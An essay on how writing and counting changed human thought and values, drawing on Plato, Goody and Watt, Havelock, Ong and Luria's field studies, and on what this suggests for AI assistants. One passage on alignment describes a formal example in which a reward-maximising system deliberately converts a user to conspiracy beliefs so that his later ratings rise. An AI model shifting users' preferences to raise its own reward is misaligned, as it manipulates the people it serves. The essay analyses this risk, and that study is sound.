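# What literacy and numeracy suggest about how AI assistance may change human values

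## Thinking tools, values, and the question AI assistants raise

Writing, written numerals and counting words are inventions that each generation learns from the one before. They let people do things they otherwise could not, such as checking a promise against a contract or comparing two small risks. Thinkers from Plato to the anthropologist Jack Goody have argued that such tools also change how people reason and what they care about. This argument now has practical importance because many people read, write and make decisions with the help of AI assistants, which are conversational programs that run on large statistical models of text. If learning to read changed what people value, an assistant that takes part in reading and writing might do the same. The values that engineers want the assistant to serve would then change as people use it.

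A *cultural cognitive technology* is an invented, socially taught tool that changes what a mind can do. The nearest established term is "cognitive artifact", which Don Norman introduced in the 1990s for devices that hold, display or work on information. Giardino (2025), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, contrasts a hammer and a pair of glasses, which add to physical powers, with a multiplication table, which supports inference. Cognitive tools also let people build on inherited knowledge. Madary (2021), in *Engineering the Minds of the Future*, takes up the philosopher Edmund Husserl's point that mathematics would hardly advance if mathematicians had to prove again every result they built on, and that written symbols spare them from doing so.

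Counting words show unusually clearly what such a tool adds. The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no word for any exact quantity, not even "one". In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) laid out spools of thread and asked fourteen Pirahã adults to put down the same number of balloons. The participants got 54 of 56 trials right when they could see the spools in a parallel line, 24 of 56 when the experimenters hid the line behind a folder, and 12 of 36 when the experimenters dropped the spools one at a time into an opaque cup. So the participants understood that one extra balloon would make the quantities unequal, but they lacked a way to keep track of an exact quantity across a gap in time or space, which number words provide. The sample came from a single village. An earlier study by Peter Gordon had found errors even when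 the objects were visible, which Frank and colleagues tentatively attributed to the batteries used in that test rolling on an uneven surface.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins makes a similar point about writing in *Cognitive Artifacts*, an encyclopedia entry with the same title as Giardino's. He argues that someone who writes down an errand and reads the note later uses other skills to do a memory task, without gaining a stronger memory. Using a tool tends to strengthen the skills it exercises and may weaken those it replaces.

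Other tools save labour without teaching their users anything, as a steam pump does when it empties a mine. The line is harder to draw for mental labour. An essay from the think tank IEET uses the mathematical biologist David Krakauer's distinction between tools that leave their users with a skill and tools that don't. Someone with a calculator can multiply 1,237 by 456 in seconds but loses that ability without it, while a practised abacus user can go on working with imagined beads. AI assistants could be either kind of tool, depending on use. A person may learn from one how to build an argument, or may just have it write the letter. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025) reports an experiment on short-term use of narrow AI tools, which found gains in efficiency but no cognitive change. Short-term use is a weak test, though, since a week of learning an alphabet would probably not change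 much either.

### Five things that look like a change of values

A *value* here is something a person treats as worth pursuing, protecting or honouring for its own sake, unlike a belief, a skill or a passing want. Researchers rarely observe values directly. They observe people's choices and answers, and the same change in a choice can have different causes.

Suppose Rosa pays two workers, Ana and Ben, who have cleared a field together for 20 coins. Ana worked six hours and Ben four. Last year Rosa would have made two equal piles. This year, after evening classes in reading and arithmetic, she gives Ana 12 coins and Ben 8. Rosa gains nothing either way, so greed does not explain it. A researcher comparing the two years might report that education had moved her from equality towards merit. At least five things could have happened:

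1. She gained a new ability to act on an old value. Rosa always thought pay should follow work, but she could not work out the shares, and equal piles were the nearest she could get.
2. She gained a new belief. Rosa used to assume that the two put in about the same hours. Now she can read the tally sheet.
3. She weighs her values differently. In both years Rosa cared about rewarding effort and about keeping the workers on good terms. Effort now counts for more.
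4. She has a new value. Exactness in money matters never had any pull on Rosa before, and now she cares about it for its own sake.
5. She has a new reasoning norm, meaning a new standard for what counts as a good reason. Last year a division needed the agreement of people who had watched the work. Now Rosa accepts a rule and a written record, even for work nobody saw.

Some of these are easy to tell apart, at least in principle. If Rosa would have accepted ready-made piles of 12 and 8 last year, arithmetic was the obstacle. If telling her the hours would have been enough, the obstacle was what she believed about them. A changed weighting should show up when the researcher varies the consequences of her choice, for instance by making Ben angrier about a small share. A new concern for exactness should persist even when exactness affects nothing else. To detect a new reasoning norm, the researcher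 could keep the hours the same and vary whether they come from a witness or a tally. A survey that asks once whether pay should follow effort makes none of these comparisons.

The five can also lead to one another. Once proportional shares are easy to work out, workers may come to expect them, and equal piles may start to look careless. An ability would then have led, over some years, to a different weighting, but that further claim needs its own evidence.

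### Drift, and a target that moves

*Value drift* is change over time in a person's or a group's values. The term is neutral and covers both giving up a prejudice and acquiring one. Values can also drift without AI. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites work by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart on how scarcity in a person's formative years favours conformity and security, while stability leaves more room for autonomy and self-expression.

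Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values and stay under human control. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) trace the concern behind it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. An *alignment target* is what the system should be faithful to, such as a user's present preferences or the values the user would hold after reflection. A common method takes the target from people's reactions. Developers collect judgments of a system's outputs, fit a numerical reward to those judgments, and train the system to maximize that reward.

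This works like a thermostat, which works because the heating has no effect on the setting. If the boiler also made the occupants like the cold, a perfect match between the room temperature and the setting would show very little about whether the heating was working properly.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works through the problem with small formal examples. In one, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone. Bob currently hates the idea and scores the first exposure at −100. Once converted, he scores each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will therefore convert him whenever it looks more than two steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. This happens even if nobody at the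 company wants it to.

One possible fix is to hold the system to Bob's initial preferences. This works if he starts out wary of conspiracies, but if he starts out believing in them, the system will feed him conspiracies indefinitely. This is a case of *value lock-in*, in which values stop adapting because something keeps pulling people back to earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues compare eight candidate targets and find that each either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use.

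For the comparison with literacy, it matters that the formal model does not distinguish between Rosa's cases. Its "cognitive state" includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how a person rates an outcome. That is reasonable for studying incentives, but such a model cannot be used to determine whether an assistant has corrected a user's facts or changed what the user cares about. It also matters that the examples concern systems with an incentive to influence users, which an alphabet does not have. If alphabets changed values anyway, then removing the incentive from an AI system would not be enough to keep its users' values from changing.

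### Large models as a cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) makes a well-known case for treating AI as a successor to writing. Farrell and colleagues describe a large model as a way for people to draw on information that other people have accumulated, and group it with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which loses most of the detail but is still useful. A large model does something similar to a vast body of text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

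The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, gives a sharper definition in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). He writes that all technologies pass from person to person, but a cultural technology changes how people pass things on, as writing, printing and sound recording did. Steam power had enormous cultural effects but was not a cultural technology in this sense. The distinction matters for values because people acquire many of their values from other people, through the channels that a cultural technology alters. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) makes this connection explicitly and treats the cultural evolution of value systems as a question that AI raises.

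Farrell and colleagues also made a negative claim in March 2025, that large models are not agents and that scaling them up will not produce agents. This claim has held up less well than their positive one. By July 2026, Tomašev and colleagues described the main use of AI as shifting towards assistants with memory and skills that act on a user's behalf. A later restatement, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, keeps the negative claim but grants that AI is "not just one of the social technologies of the past". The positive claim does not depend on the negative one, because a system that carries out tasks can still change how culture passes between people, much as a teacher or a priest does.

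### Where the comparison may break

Four features of assistants have no close counterpart in a script or a set of numerals.

*Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) contrasts writing, which stores thoughts that someone has already had, with AI, which can rework them and generate others. Someone who uses a catalogue still has to judge the source it leads to. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) observe in *AI is (not) the new* that a language model instead gives its user a finished answer, with the sources already blended together. If literacy changed people by making them do a certain kind of mental work, an assistant that does the work for them could have a weaker or opposite effect.

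An assistant with memory can also adapt to its user, by updating its model of that person and tailoring its replies to match. Tomašev and colleagues expect closer tailoring to give the assistant more influence, because people trust a system that seems to understand them. An alphabet is the same for everyone who learns it, so any effect literacy had on values did not depend on this kind of tailoring.

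Ownership also matters, because the company that runs an assistant can alter its behaviour for all its users. Farrell and colleagues worry about centralised ownership mostly on economic grounds, but it matters for values as well. As Gabriel and Ghazavi point out, designers can load a richer set of values into an AI system than into a simple artefact. Literacy seldom arrived without somebody's values attached either, since churches and states ran schools, chose the primers and decided what children would read in them. But an assistant, unlike a primer, can change what it teaches in the middle of a conversation.

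Finally, AI assistants have spread much faster than literacy did. Writing is more than five thousand years old, but most of the world's adults could not read until well into the twentieth century. AI assistants reached a mass public within a few years. Literacy's slow spread gave societies time to adjust and let researchers compare readers and non-readers who lived side by side. People who have never used an AI assistant may soon be too few, or too unusual in other ways, to serve as a comparison group.

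### Three links from scripts to assistants

The inference from scripts to AI requires three claims to be true: that learning the tool changes thinking, that the changed thinking changes values, and that AI resembles the earlier tools in whatever respect caused these changes. If each claim has a 70% chance of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is about one in three.

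No single kind of study covers all of this. Tests of readers and non-readers can help show whether literacy changes thinking, but they face a *confound*, something that varies with the supposed cause and could explain the result instead. Madary gives a plausible example, which is that people with more natural aptitude may stay in school longer. Studies of school reforms can deal with that problem, but they have another. If people who got extra schooling later hold different values, the cause may be their reasoning, their wages, their teachers or a move to the city. Only an effect of reasoning would support the step from thinking to values.

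How closely AI resembles literacy is partly a matter of argument, which measurements of readers cannot settle. Qadri and colleagues complain that people who compare AI to the printing press seldom say which property the comparison depends on. They distinguish effects of a mechanism itself from effects that depend on circumstances. Presses made identical copies wherever they ran, but splitting the Catholic Church also took vernacular translations and princes willing to protect reformers. The comparison between AI and literacy likewise depends on what caused any effect of literacy on values. If it came from practice in reasoning about unfamiliar premises, an assistant resembles writing only to the extent that its users still do the reasoning. If it came from reading about strangers' lives, much depends on what the assistant shows its users. If it came from schooling, the closest equivalent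 in AI may be the company that trains the model.

Experiments on people who use AI do not depend on how closely AI resembles literacy or numeracy, because they study AI use directly. But they cannot yet include a generation that grew up with AI assistants, and the boldest claims about literacy concern changes on that scale.

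## Arguments that writing changes how people think and what they value

The boldest claims about literacy concern ancient Greece, and a famous complaint about it comes from there too. Plato, in *Phaedrus*, has Socrates tell a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents writing and offers it to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that it will harm both. Socrates then adds reasons of his own, and the whole makes an argument with five steps:

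1. People keep a good memory only by using it.
2. People who can look things up in external marks will use their memory less, so it will weaken.
3. Understanding comes from a teacher who can answer questions and suit the lesson to the pupil.
4. A text can do neither. It gives the same reply to every question, and it reaches people who will misunderstand it as easily as people who won't.
5. Readers will therefore take in a great deal that they don't understand and will think themselves wise. They will have "the show of wisdom without the reality".

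Socrates says the one serious use of writing is to remind people of what they already know. In the story, Theuth also invented numbers and arithmetic, but Socrates leaves out what Thamus thought of them.

The worry about memory is separate from the worry about false wisdom, since a reader with a perfect memory could still mistake recall for understanding. Step 4 applies only to text. An AI assistant answers questions and adjusts to the person asking, so that objection doesn't apply to it, although its users may still come to feel wiser than they are. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates says the complete speaker can tell which sort of person is influenced by which sort of speech, but he insists that such a speaker must also know the truth (translation from Perseus, an online library of classical texts).

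Most of this is about knowledge, but in *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt also read Plato as holding that a person absorbs essential values better through long contact with a guide than through books.

### From fixed text to scepticism

Goody and Watt's essay is the best-known statement of what the psychologist David Olson calls the literacy hypothesis. This is the claim that many differences in thought and society between periods and cultures come largely from changes in the means of communication, above all the invention of writing.

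The essay starts with societies that have no writing, where culture passes from person to person in conversation. People remember what still matters to them and forget the rest, so the tradition changes to fit the present without anyone noticing. Around 1900 the Gonja of northern Ghana said that the founder of their state had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become king. Two of the divisions then disappeared, and sixty years later the Gonja said that he had five sons.

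Writing interrupts this process because the old version survives, so people can compare two accounts and see that they differ. Goody and Watt think this happened in Greece after the Homeric poems were written down, between about 750 and 650 BC. Within a century or two, Greek authors were complaining about their inherited tradition. Hecataeus, who collected family histories, wrote that "the stories the Greeks tell are many and in my opinion ridiculous". People without writing have doubts too, but Goody and Watt argue that those doubts stay personal, whereas later critics can build on a written objection. They think this accumulated criticism led people to distinguish history from myth, and then to develop formal logic.

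The argument is weakest where it assumes that people who see a contradiction become sceptical. In Goody and Watt's account of the Tiv of Nigeria, British administrators wrote down Tiv genealogies for use in court cases. Forty years later the Tiv said the written versions were wrong, while the officials insisted that those versions were right. Both sides could compare a fixed text with living memory, but neither began to doubt its own source. Some Greeks also avoided scepticism about embarrassing stories of the gods by reading them as allegory.

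In a passage reproduced in New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, Goody wrote that literacy encouraged criticism but also the orthodoxy of the book. Anyone who accepts both effects has to say when to expect each, or no evidence could count against the theory.

### Where the argument reaches values

Goody and Watt discuss values only late in the essay, and mostly in connection with choice. A literate culture has no way of discarding what it has recorded, so it grows until nobody can take in more than a fraction of it. Each reader has to choose what to take in, and different readers choose differently. Writing also encourages private thought, since someone who keeps a diary can examine their own experience and check their memory against what they wrote. Goody and Watt connect both effects with a stronger emphasis on the individual. They also describe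 drawbacks, including alienation and the loss of "a single, ready-made orientation to life".

But reading different books can make people differ more without making anyone value individuality more. Goody and Watt also concede that even in literate societies people pass on values and attitudes mainly face to face, and that anyone can avoid a written tradition by not reading. If they are right, literacy should change people's knowledge more than their values.

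One of their examples is the philosopher Xenophanes, who objected that the gods of Homer and Hesiod did "everything that is disgraceful and blameworthy among men". He could make that objection only because he already thought such conduct disgraceful. Writing may have helped him apply an old value to the gods rather than giving him a new one.

The classicist Eric Havelock made a much stronger claim in *The Alphabetic Mind* (1986), where he calls moral philosophy "a creation of alphabetic literacy". He holds that moral judgement, in the sense of sorting all conduct under universal rules of right and wrong, began in Athens in the late fifth century BC. He argues that an oral culture has to store anything important in a form that people can memorise, and that stories about agents doing things are easier to memorise than definitions. Once people could store this material in alphabetic writing,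 the grammar could change, and authors could write at length in sentences of the form "X is Y". For example, in Hesiod's *Works and Days*, an early Greek poem, justice runs a race, weeps as men drag her away and sits beside Zeus to complain, whereas in Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether justice is telling the truth and returning what one has taken.

The contrast is between a poem and a philosophical treatise, so some of it may come from genre. It is also a contrast in how people discussed justice, which Hesiod plainly cared about. He warns lords who give crooked judgements that Zeus has guards watching them, and promises that cities which treat strangers fairly will flourish. In *The Greek Concept of Justice*, Havelock himself finds a good deal about justice in Homer, although the epics never state the idea directly. He documents something closer to a new reasoning norm, a demand for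 definitions that hold in every case, than to a new value.

The literary scholar Walter Ong argues in *Orality and Literacy* that where knowledge vanishes unless somebody keeps repeating it, a society honours the elders who can repeat it. Once books preserve that knowledge, he says, elders lose standing and younger people who discover something new gain it. But people may always have honoured whoever knew the most. Writing would then have changed their beliefs about who that was, but not their values. It would be evidence of a change in values if people kept preferring young discoverers even on subjects where the elders still knew more.

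*Unpackaging literacy* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) describes Olson's 1975 view that experience with written text leads people to draw conclusions from the wording of statements instead of from what they have observed. This is a change in reasoning norms, and it could occur without changing a person's values.

### The special claim for the alphabet

Goody and Watt give much of the credit to the alphabet in particular. They argue that a script that is hard to learn stays with a small elite, who have an interest in keeping society as it is. They estimate that reading Chinese requires at least 3,000 characters and that full proficiency takes about twenty years, whereas Plato set aside three years for learning to read and write Greek. They also argue that signs that stand for things tend to fix the existing picture of the world, while signs that stand for sounds can record whatever anyone says,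 including private reactions. Havelock even traces the industrial and military power of the West to alphabetic communication.

Kathleen Gough challenged this in a chapter on China and India for a volume that Goody edited in 1968. According to *Rethinking the Goody Myth* (Cole and Cole, 2006), she showed that non-alphabetic scripts can spread very widely, which undercuts the argument from difficulty. She also denied that literacy everywhere promotes democracy or teaches people to question myth and authority. India poses a further problem. By Goody and Watt's own account, it adopted a script from the Semitic family, which records sounds, yet writing there tended to consolidate the existing tradition. They say the same of ancient Palestine, where about six centuries passed between the time the script was adopted and the time an official text of the Torah was published.

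Even the Greek evidence cannot separate the alphabet's effects from those of other changes. Goody and Watt mention a revival of trade, a decentralised political system and imports of cheap papyrus in the same period. Societies that later adopted alphabetic writing on a wide scale, such as Rome, also imported other parts of Greek culture, so Greece is the only original case. A weaker version of the argument from difficulty still holds without giving the alphabet a special role. A tool that is easy to learn reaches more people, so its effects, whatever they are, spread further. AI assistants are very easy to learn because they take ordinary language as input.

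Goody welcomed Gough's corrections and replied that he was describing necessary causes, not sufficient ones. This explains why some societies had writing and changed little, but it does not rescue his claim about the alphabet if large numbers of people can become readers without one. In *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977) he conceded more. He described critical thinkers in non-literate societies, drawing on his own work in Ghana, and wrote that thought also influences communication. He argued that scholars had exaggerated the gap between oral and literate minds by recording what they saw in lists and tables, which make categories look tidier than they are. He still held that writing makes some kinds of thinking easier and that the effects build up over generations.

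### Texts or practices

The anthropologist Brian Street and other critics objected that Goody still treated literacy as having the same effects whatever people use it for. In their view, the effects come from the social practices around texts. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole developed a version of this idea from their fieldwork among the Vai of Liberia. They define a practice as something people do repeatedly, for a socially organised purpose, with a particular technology and body of knowledge. Writing a letter to a relative about a death in the family is a different practice from writing a letter to show a teacher that one has mastered the form, and it calls on different skills.

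Scribner and Cole studied cognition, but the idea extends easily to values. People writing the letter about a death practice meeting obligations to kin, while those writing the school letter practice doing well in front of a teacher. If one person wrote only the first kind of letter and another wrote only the second, they might come to care about different things even if they used the same script equally well.

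In their 1978 article Scribner and Cole also objected to inferring how individuals think from the history of their culture. A literature can become more sceptical because a few sceptics find readers, without most people thinking any differently. And a way of reasoning that first needed writing may no longer need it, since teachers and television can pass it on through speech. Comparisons of readers and non-readers in a modern country may therefore understate the effects of writing, because the non-readers may have picked up some of them second-hand. For the same reason, people who hand their writing over to an AI assistant would not necessarily lose the habits of thought that writing first made possible.

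Michael Cole later defended Goody. He and Jennifer Cole argue that critics had attacked a "Goody myth", in which literacy by itself turns static, forgetful societies into rational and possibly democratic ones. For every passage that sounds like this, they find another in which Goody makes the effects depend on circumstances. John Halverson, one of the critics, thought the two kinds of passage contradicted each other, but both can be right if literacy readily produces these effects only under certain conditions.

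Cole and Cole are right that Goody's 1963 essay already contains the caveats about trade, politics and papyrus. But the caveats have little effect on its main argument, which is that writing changes how people think, and Cole and Cole admit that Goody's own ambiguities contributed to the myth. In 1977 Goody relied on developmental psychologists, among them Alexander Luria, who had interviewed literate and non-literate people in Central Asia and interpreted the differences as steps in mental development. That interpretation is close to the old idea that non-literate people think like children, and in 1979 the anthropologist Christopher Hallpike drew that conclusion.

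### Signs as mental tools

Much of this work draws on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that minds form as people take over the tools of their culture, including its writing systems. He saw signs as tools that people use on their own thinking. He thought writing was especially demanding because written marks stand for words, which already stand for experience, and do so without voice or intonation. Writers also address only an imagined reader, so they have to spell out what a listener could have asked about.

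Scribner applied the same idea to numbers in a 1968 paper that the Laboratory of Comparative Human Cognition (1992) published after her death. She noted that hours, minutes and a number system built on zero have no counterpart in nature. Yet such inventions become part of the world people grow up in, and from there part of how they think.

More recently, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes has similarly argued in *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) that culture gives people mental mechanisms as well as things to think about. Reading is a clear case, because writing is too recent for a reading mechanism to have evolved by natural selection. Heyes proposes that imitation, language and the understanding of other people's minds also depend on mechanisms that people acquire from one another.

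These theories explain how a tool's effects could last when the tool is out of reach, as when abacus users calculate with imagined beads. They do not explain why anyone's values would change, since a person who can read may read scripture or racing results. Vygotsky also overstated the effects of writing. Cole and Cole point out that literacy and schooling came together in his time and place, so effects he credited to writing may have come from school.

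### Four routes from tool to value

These arguments suggest four ways that learning to use a tool could change values. Each implies predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The simplest route is through *new options*. A tool lets people do something new, and they come to care about it. Someone who starts a diary to keep track of debts may end up prizing privacy. Two findings would count against this route. The first is that non-readers made the same choices as readers as soon as they could call on a scribe, because they would have had the value already and lacked only the means. The second is that people gave up the new activity without regret as soon as it became inconvenient.

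Goody and Watt emphasise *new comparisons* as a way that writing changes values. A written record lets people compare their commitments with those of their ancestors or of strangers, and they give up some of them as a result. A researcher could test this by giving equally able readers either conflicting accounts or a single account. If those who read conflicting accounts revised no more of their commitments than the others, comparison would not be the cause. An assistant that merges its sources into one answer might prevent these comparisons, because the user never sees the disagreement.

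Vygotsky's idea of an imagined reader suggests that writing may change people's values by giving them *new audiences*. Writers address people who are absent, unknown or not yet born, and having to make sense to strangers may lead them to care what strangers think or how they fare. If this explanation is right, writing for the public should do more than writing only to family to make people care about strangers.

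Havelock and Olson point to *new standards of justification*. People who learn to ask for definitions, records and explicit premises may start to ask for them in moral matters too. Values that are easy to state as rules would then gain influence over values that rest on custom or an elder's word. It would count against this argument if people who reasoned from stated premises in a classroom test still settled quarrels at home by custom, or if communities without writing already demanded the same kind of justification. Ong notes that judges in oral cultures decide cases by citing relevant proverbs, which are a public standard, though a different one from written rules.

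The routes should also affect different people. In the ancient world, people mostly heard books read aloud, often by a slave. A listener can learn of a new way to live or notice that two stories conflict, but gets no practice in writing for strangers or building a case on paper. If listeners' values changed as much as writers' did, new options and new comparisons would be a likelier explanation than practice in writing.

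## Field comparisons of readers and non-readers

Claims about how writing changed the Greeks rest on surviving texts, but Alexander Luria, one of the psychologists Goody later relied on, could question living people. In 1931 and 1932 he led two expeditions to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, in Soviet Central Asia, where almost nobody in the villages could read and the government had begun to open schools and literacy courses. Vygotsky helped plan the work but was too ill to travel. He and Luria expected that people who took up the new way of life would start to reason differently within a few years.

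### How Luria tested people

Luria's *The Making of Mind* describes five groups. Two could not read and had little contact with the new order: women in remote villages, whom only female interviewers could visit, and peasants who still farmed for themselves. The other three were women with almost no training in literacy who were taking short courses for kindergarten teachers; collective-farm officials and young activists, many of them barely literate; and women at a teachers' school with two or three years of study.

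Luria worried that strangers with odd questions would make people suspicious, so his team started with long conversations in a tea house or around a campfire. They introduced the tasks later, and these resembled riddles that the villagers already knew. The interviewer argued with people's answers, often by saying that "one fellow" had answered differently, while an assistant took notes. This method brought out people's reasons, which a written test would have missed. But the counts are rough, because bystanders joined in and the interviewers pressed some people harder than others.

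In one task the interviewers showed people drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and asked which ones were alike. A schooled person usually removes the log, because the others are tools. Rakmat, a thirty-year-old peasant who could not read, kept all four, since the tools are no use without wood. When the interviewer said another man had left out the log, Rakmat guessed that the man had plenty of firewood. *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes* (Khan, 2014) reprints Luria's counts. Of 26 non-literate peasants, 21 grouped things by practical situation, 1 grouped them by category and 4 mixed the two methods. Of 10 farm administrators who could read a little, 7 grouped by category and 3 mixed the methods. All 12 young people with a year or two of school grouped by category.

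Rakmat did not seem to lack the concept. He agreed that no single word covered both pliers and wheels, but he didn't think this decided which things belonged together. Other answers fit Luria's view better. Three men stretched the word "tool" to cover logs, and one of them included a board that held back water in an irrigation ditch. Luria concluded that these men used words to connect things that work together, whereas schooled people used them to sort things into classes.

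Some answers were about what is good or useful. One man in Khan's examples removed the bottle from a set with a glass, a saucepan and eyeglasses, because there might be vodka in it and vodka is harmful. When the interviewer said that a child did not belong with three adults, Rakmat objected that the boy could fetch things for them and would learn. Luria treated such answers as a style of thinking. They may also reflect what these men cared about, but the task could not measure that.

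### The man who would not discuss white bears

The best-known part of the study used syllogisms, which are problems where two statements together imply a conclusion. Luria gave two to a 37-year-old villager. In the first, Luria said that cotton grows only where it is hot and dry and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton can grow there.

The man said he didn't know, because he had only ever been in the Kashgar country. When the interviewer pressed him, he said that cotton would not grow on damp, poor land, and then that it would not grow in England if it was cold there. He drew the inference Luria wanted, but only conditionally. He would not accept that England is cold, because his people had never been there.

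The interviewer then gave the man a problem about bears. In the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white. Novaya Zemlya, a group of Arctic islands, is in the far north. What colour are the bears there? The man answered that he had seen a black bear and never any other kind, and that each place has its own animals. When the interviewer repeated the problem, the man said, "We always speak only of what we see". The interviewer asked what the words of the problem implied, and the man replied that only somebody who had been there could answer. He said people could believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear and told them about it. But he had not seen one himself, and the interviewer did not claim to have either.

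A young Uzbek then said that, from the interviewer's words, the bears must be white. The interviewer asked which of the two men was right. The older man replied, "What I know, I say, and nothing beyond that!" He did not say that the younger man was wrong.

Luria took refusals like this as signs of a missing skill. He granted that non-literate people reasoned well about things they knew, but he thought they had not learned to use syllogisms to reach conclusions beyond their experience. In his account, they distrusted premises from outside their own lives and did not treat them as universal, so they saw the problem as three unrelated sentences.

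The other reading is that the man was following a reasoning norm about testimony. He said that people should speak only about what they have seen or have heard from a trustworthy witness, and he deduced from this general rule that he could not say what colour the bears were, because he had not seen them. Michael Cole, who edited the English translation of Luria's *Cognitive Development*, prefers a reading of this kind. In his foreword, he suggests that people with some schooling had started to apply ways of thinking they already had to the kind of conversation the experimenters wanted, rather than gaining new ones.

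The counts give some support to both readings. In Khan's tables, 9 of 15 non-literate peasants solved the syllogisms about familiar things straight away, and the other 6 did so once the interviewer asked what followed "from your words". That phrase makes it clear to people that they are reasoning from the interviewer's claim, not vouching for one of their own. Someone with a strict norm about testimony would need that clarification, and it doesn't teach any logic. With unfamiliar things such as the bears, 2 of the 15 succeeded at first, 4 more succeeded after the prompt, and the other 9 never did.

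Those nine may have lacked the skill, or they may have kept to the norm despite the prompt. The man in the dialogue heard several versions of the prompt and still refused. Luria also gave people a simpler task, which provides a better argument for a missing skill. He asked them to repeat a syllogism before solving it. It stated that precious metals do not rust and that gold is a precious metal. One person repeated this as "Precious metals rust. Precious gold rusts", and others turned the statements into questions. A norm about testimony does not easily explain these mistakes, because repeating a stranger's sentence does not commit anyone to its truth. But the sentences may just have been hard to remember for people who saw no point in them.

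Arithmetic problems produced a similar pattern. When Luria's team asked how long it would take to travel between villages, people often replied that they had never been to that village or had never owned a bicycle. According to Khan, they easily solved the same kind of problem when it was about money or pieces of bread. So at least part of the difficulty was accepting the story rather than doing the arithmetic.

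A researcher could have separated the two readings by having an old traveller tell the villagers that all the bears he saw in the far north were white, and then asking them about a bear from a particular island there. If the norm was the obstacle, most of those who had refused should now answer. If they still could not connect the two statements, Luria would be right about the skill.

The evidence suggests that many of the refusals, including the famous one, came from a norm against speaking beyond one's knowledge, though others may reflect a missing skill. Either way, the evidence does not show a change in values. The norm is close to honesty, and Khan reports that some villagers indicated they did not want to lie. Schooled people who said the bears were white had not necessarily become less honest. They may have learned a second way of talking, where "white" means only "white, if what you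 say is true", which is almost exactly what the young Uzbek said.

### Questions about one's own character

Luria also asked people to describe themselves, a task closer to values than his others. Ong quotes several of the answers in the chapter *Some psychodynamics of orality*. The interviewers asked a 38-year-old man from a mountain pasture camp what his good qualities and shortcomings were. He said that he used to be very poor and now had a wife and children. When they asked if he would like to be different, he said it would be good to have a little more land. On his shortcomings, he said that he had sown one pood of wheat (about 16 kilograms) that year and that "we're gradually fixing the shortcomings". When the interviewer explained that some people are calm and others hot-tempered, he replied that his people behaved well, because otherwise nobody would respect them. A 36-year-old peasant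 declined to judge his own heart and told the interviewer to ask others.

Ong concludes that for these men judgement came from outside rather than from within. But the word "shortcomings" may have misled them. *Cognitive Development* (Luria, 1974) lists "the recognition and correction of shortcomings" among the new activities on collective farms, where people met to review their work plans. A man who knew the word from those meetings would naturally answer by talking about his wheat. If so, Luria was partly measuring whether people had learned to apply the word to their own personality.

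The peasant who told a stranger to ask the neighbours may have been modest, or may have sensibly thought they were better judges, so his answer doesn't show that he had no standards of his own. The herder's answer does show that he valued respect, but Luria would have needed to ask schooled people how much they valued it before he could say anything had changed.

Ong raises the objection that all of these tasks are schoolroom questions, in which the interviewer already knows the answer and wants to see if the other person can produce it. People outside school seldom ask such questions, and someone who is asked one may reasonably wonder what the stranger wants. Ong thinks this unfamiliarity supports his case, since he traces such questions to a culture of texts. But he also points out that written examinations came into general use only thousands of years after writing, which means many readers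 must never have taken one.

### What changed besides reading

The people Luria compared differed in much more than literacy. The government opened schools and literacy courses while it was also breaking up the old class structure, setting up collective farms and starting to bring women out of seclusion. Luria chose the region because so much was changing at once. This made large differences easier to find, but it also made their causes harder to separate. He also compared different people at one time instead of following the same people as they learned. Villagers who became farm officials, or women who won a place at a teachers' school, may have been unusual before they started.

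The counts that Khan reprints give one clue about literacy itself, because the women on the kindergarten courses had almost none.

| Group | Gave shapes geometric names | Sorted wool and silk by basic colour |
|---|---|---|
| Village women who could not read | 0% | 54.5% |
| Women on kindergarten courses, almost no literacy | 14.7% | 93.7% |
| Collective-farm administrators | 41.0% | 94.2% |
| Women at a teachers' school | 84.8% | 100% |

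The village women called a circle a plate or a moon, and named shades of wool after things such as calf dung and peaches. Some of them refused to sort the wool because no two skeins were the same. The women on the courses could barely read, but they sorted it almost as readily as the trainee teachers did, so reading cannot have been the main reason they sorted more readily than the village women. People learn geometric names such as "triangle" in lessons, and the use of these names rises more steadily with schooling than sorting does. The groups had between 10 and 35 members, so small differences between them mean little.

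Luria concluded that thinking changed with people's practical activities, and above all with formal schooling, rather than with literacy alone. Later readers who cite him as evidence for the effects of writing make a narrower claim than he did.

Politics also affected the research. In *Revolutionary Thinking*, a doctoral thesis on Luria, Proctor (2016) describes the expeditions as an attempt to show that collectivisation improved people's minds. The government was often imposing collective farms by force, and Proctor thinks Luria and his colleagues probably knew this. Villagers had good reason to be careful about what they told educated visitors with official backing. That may explain some of the refusals to speak about distant places, but probably not most of them, because Scribner and Cole later collected similar answers among the Kpelle of Liberia, far from Soviet politics. In one problem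 that Khan quotes from their work, Spider and black deer always eat together, and Spider is eating. Asked whether the deer is eating, a man replied that it walks about the forest all day eating green leaves, and then rests.

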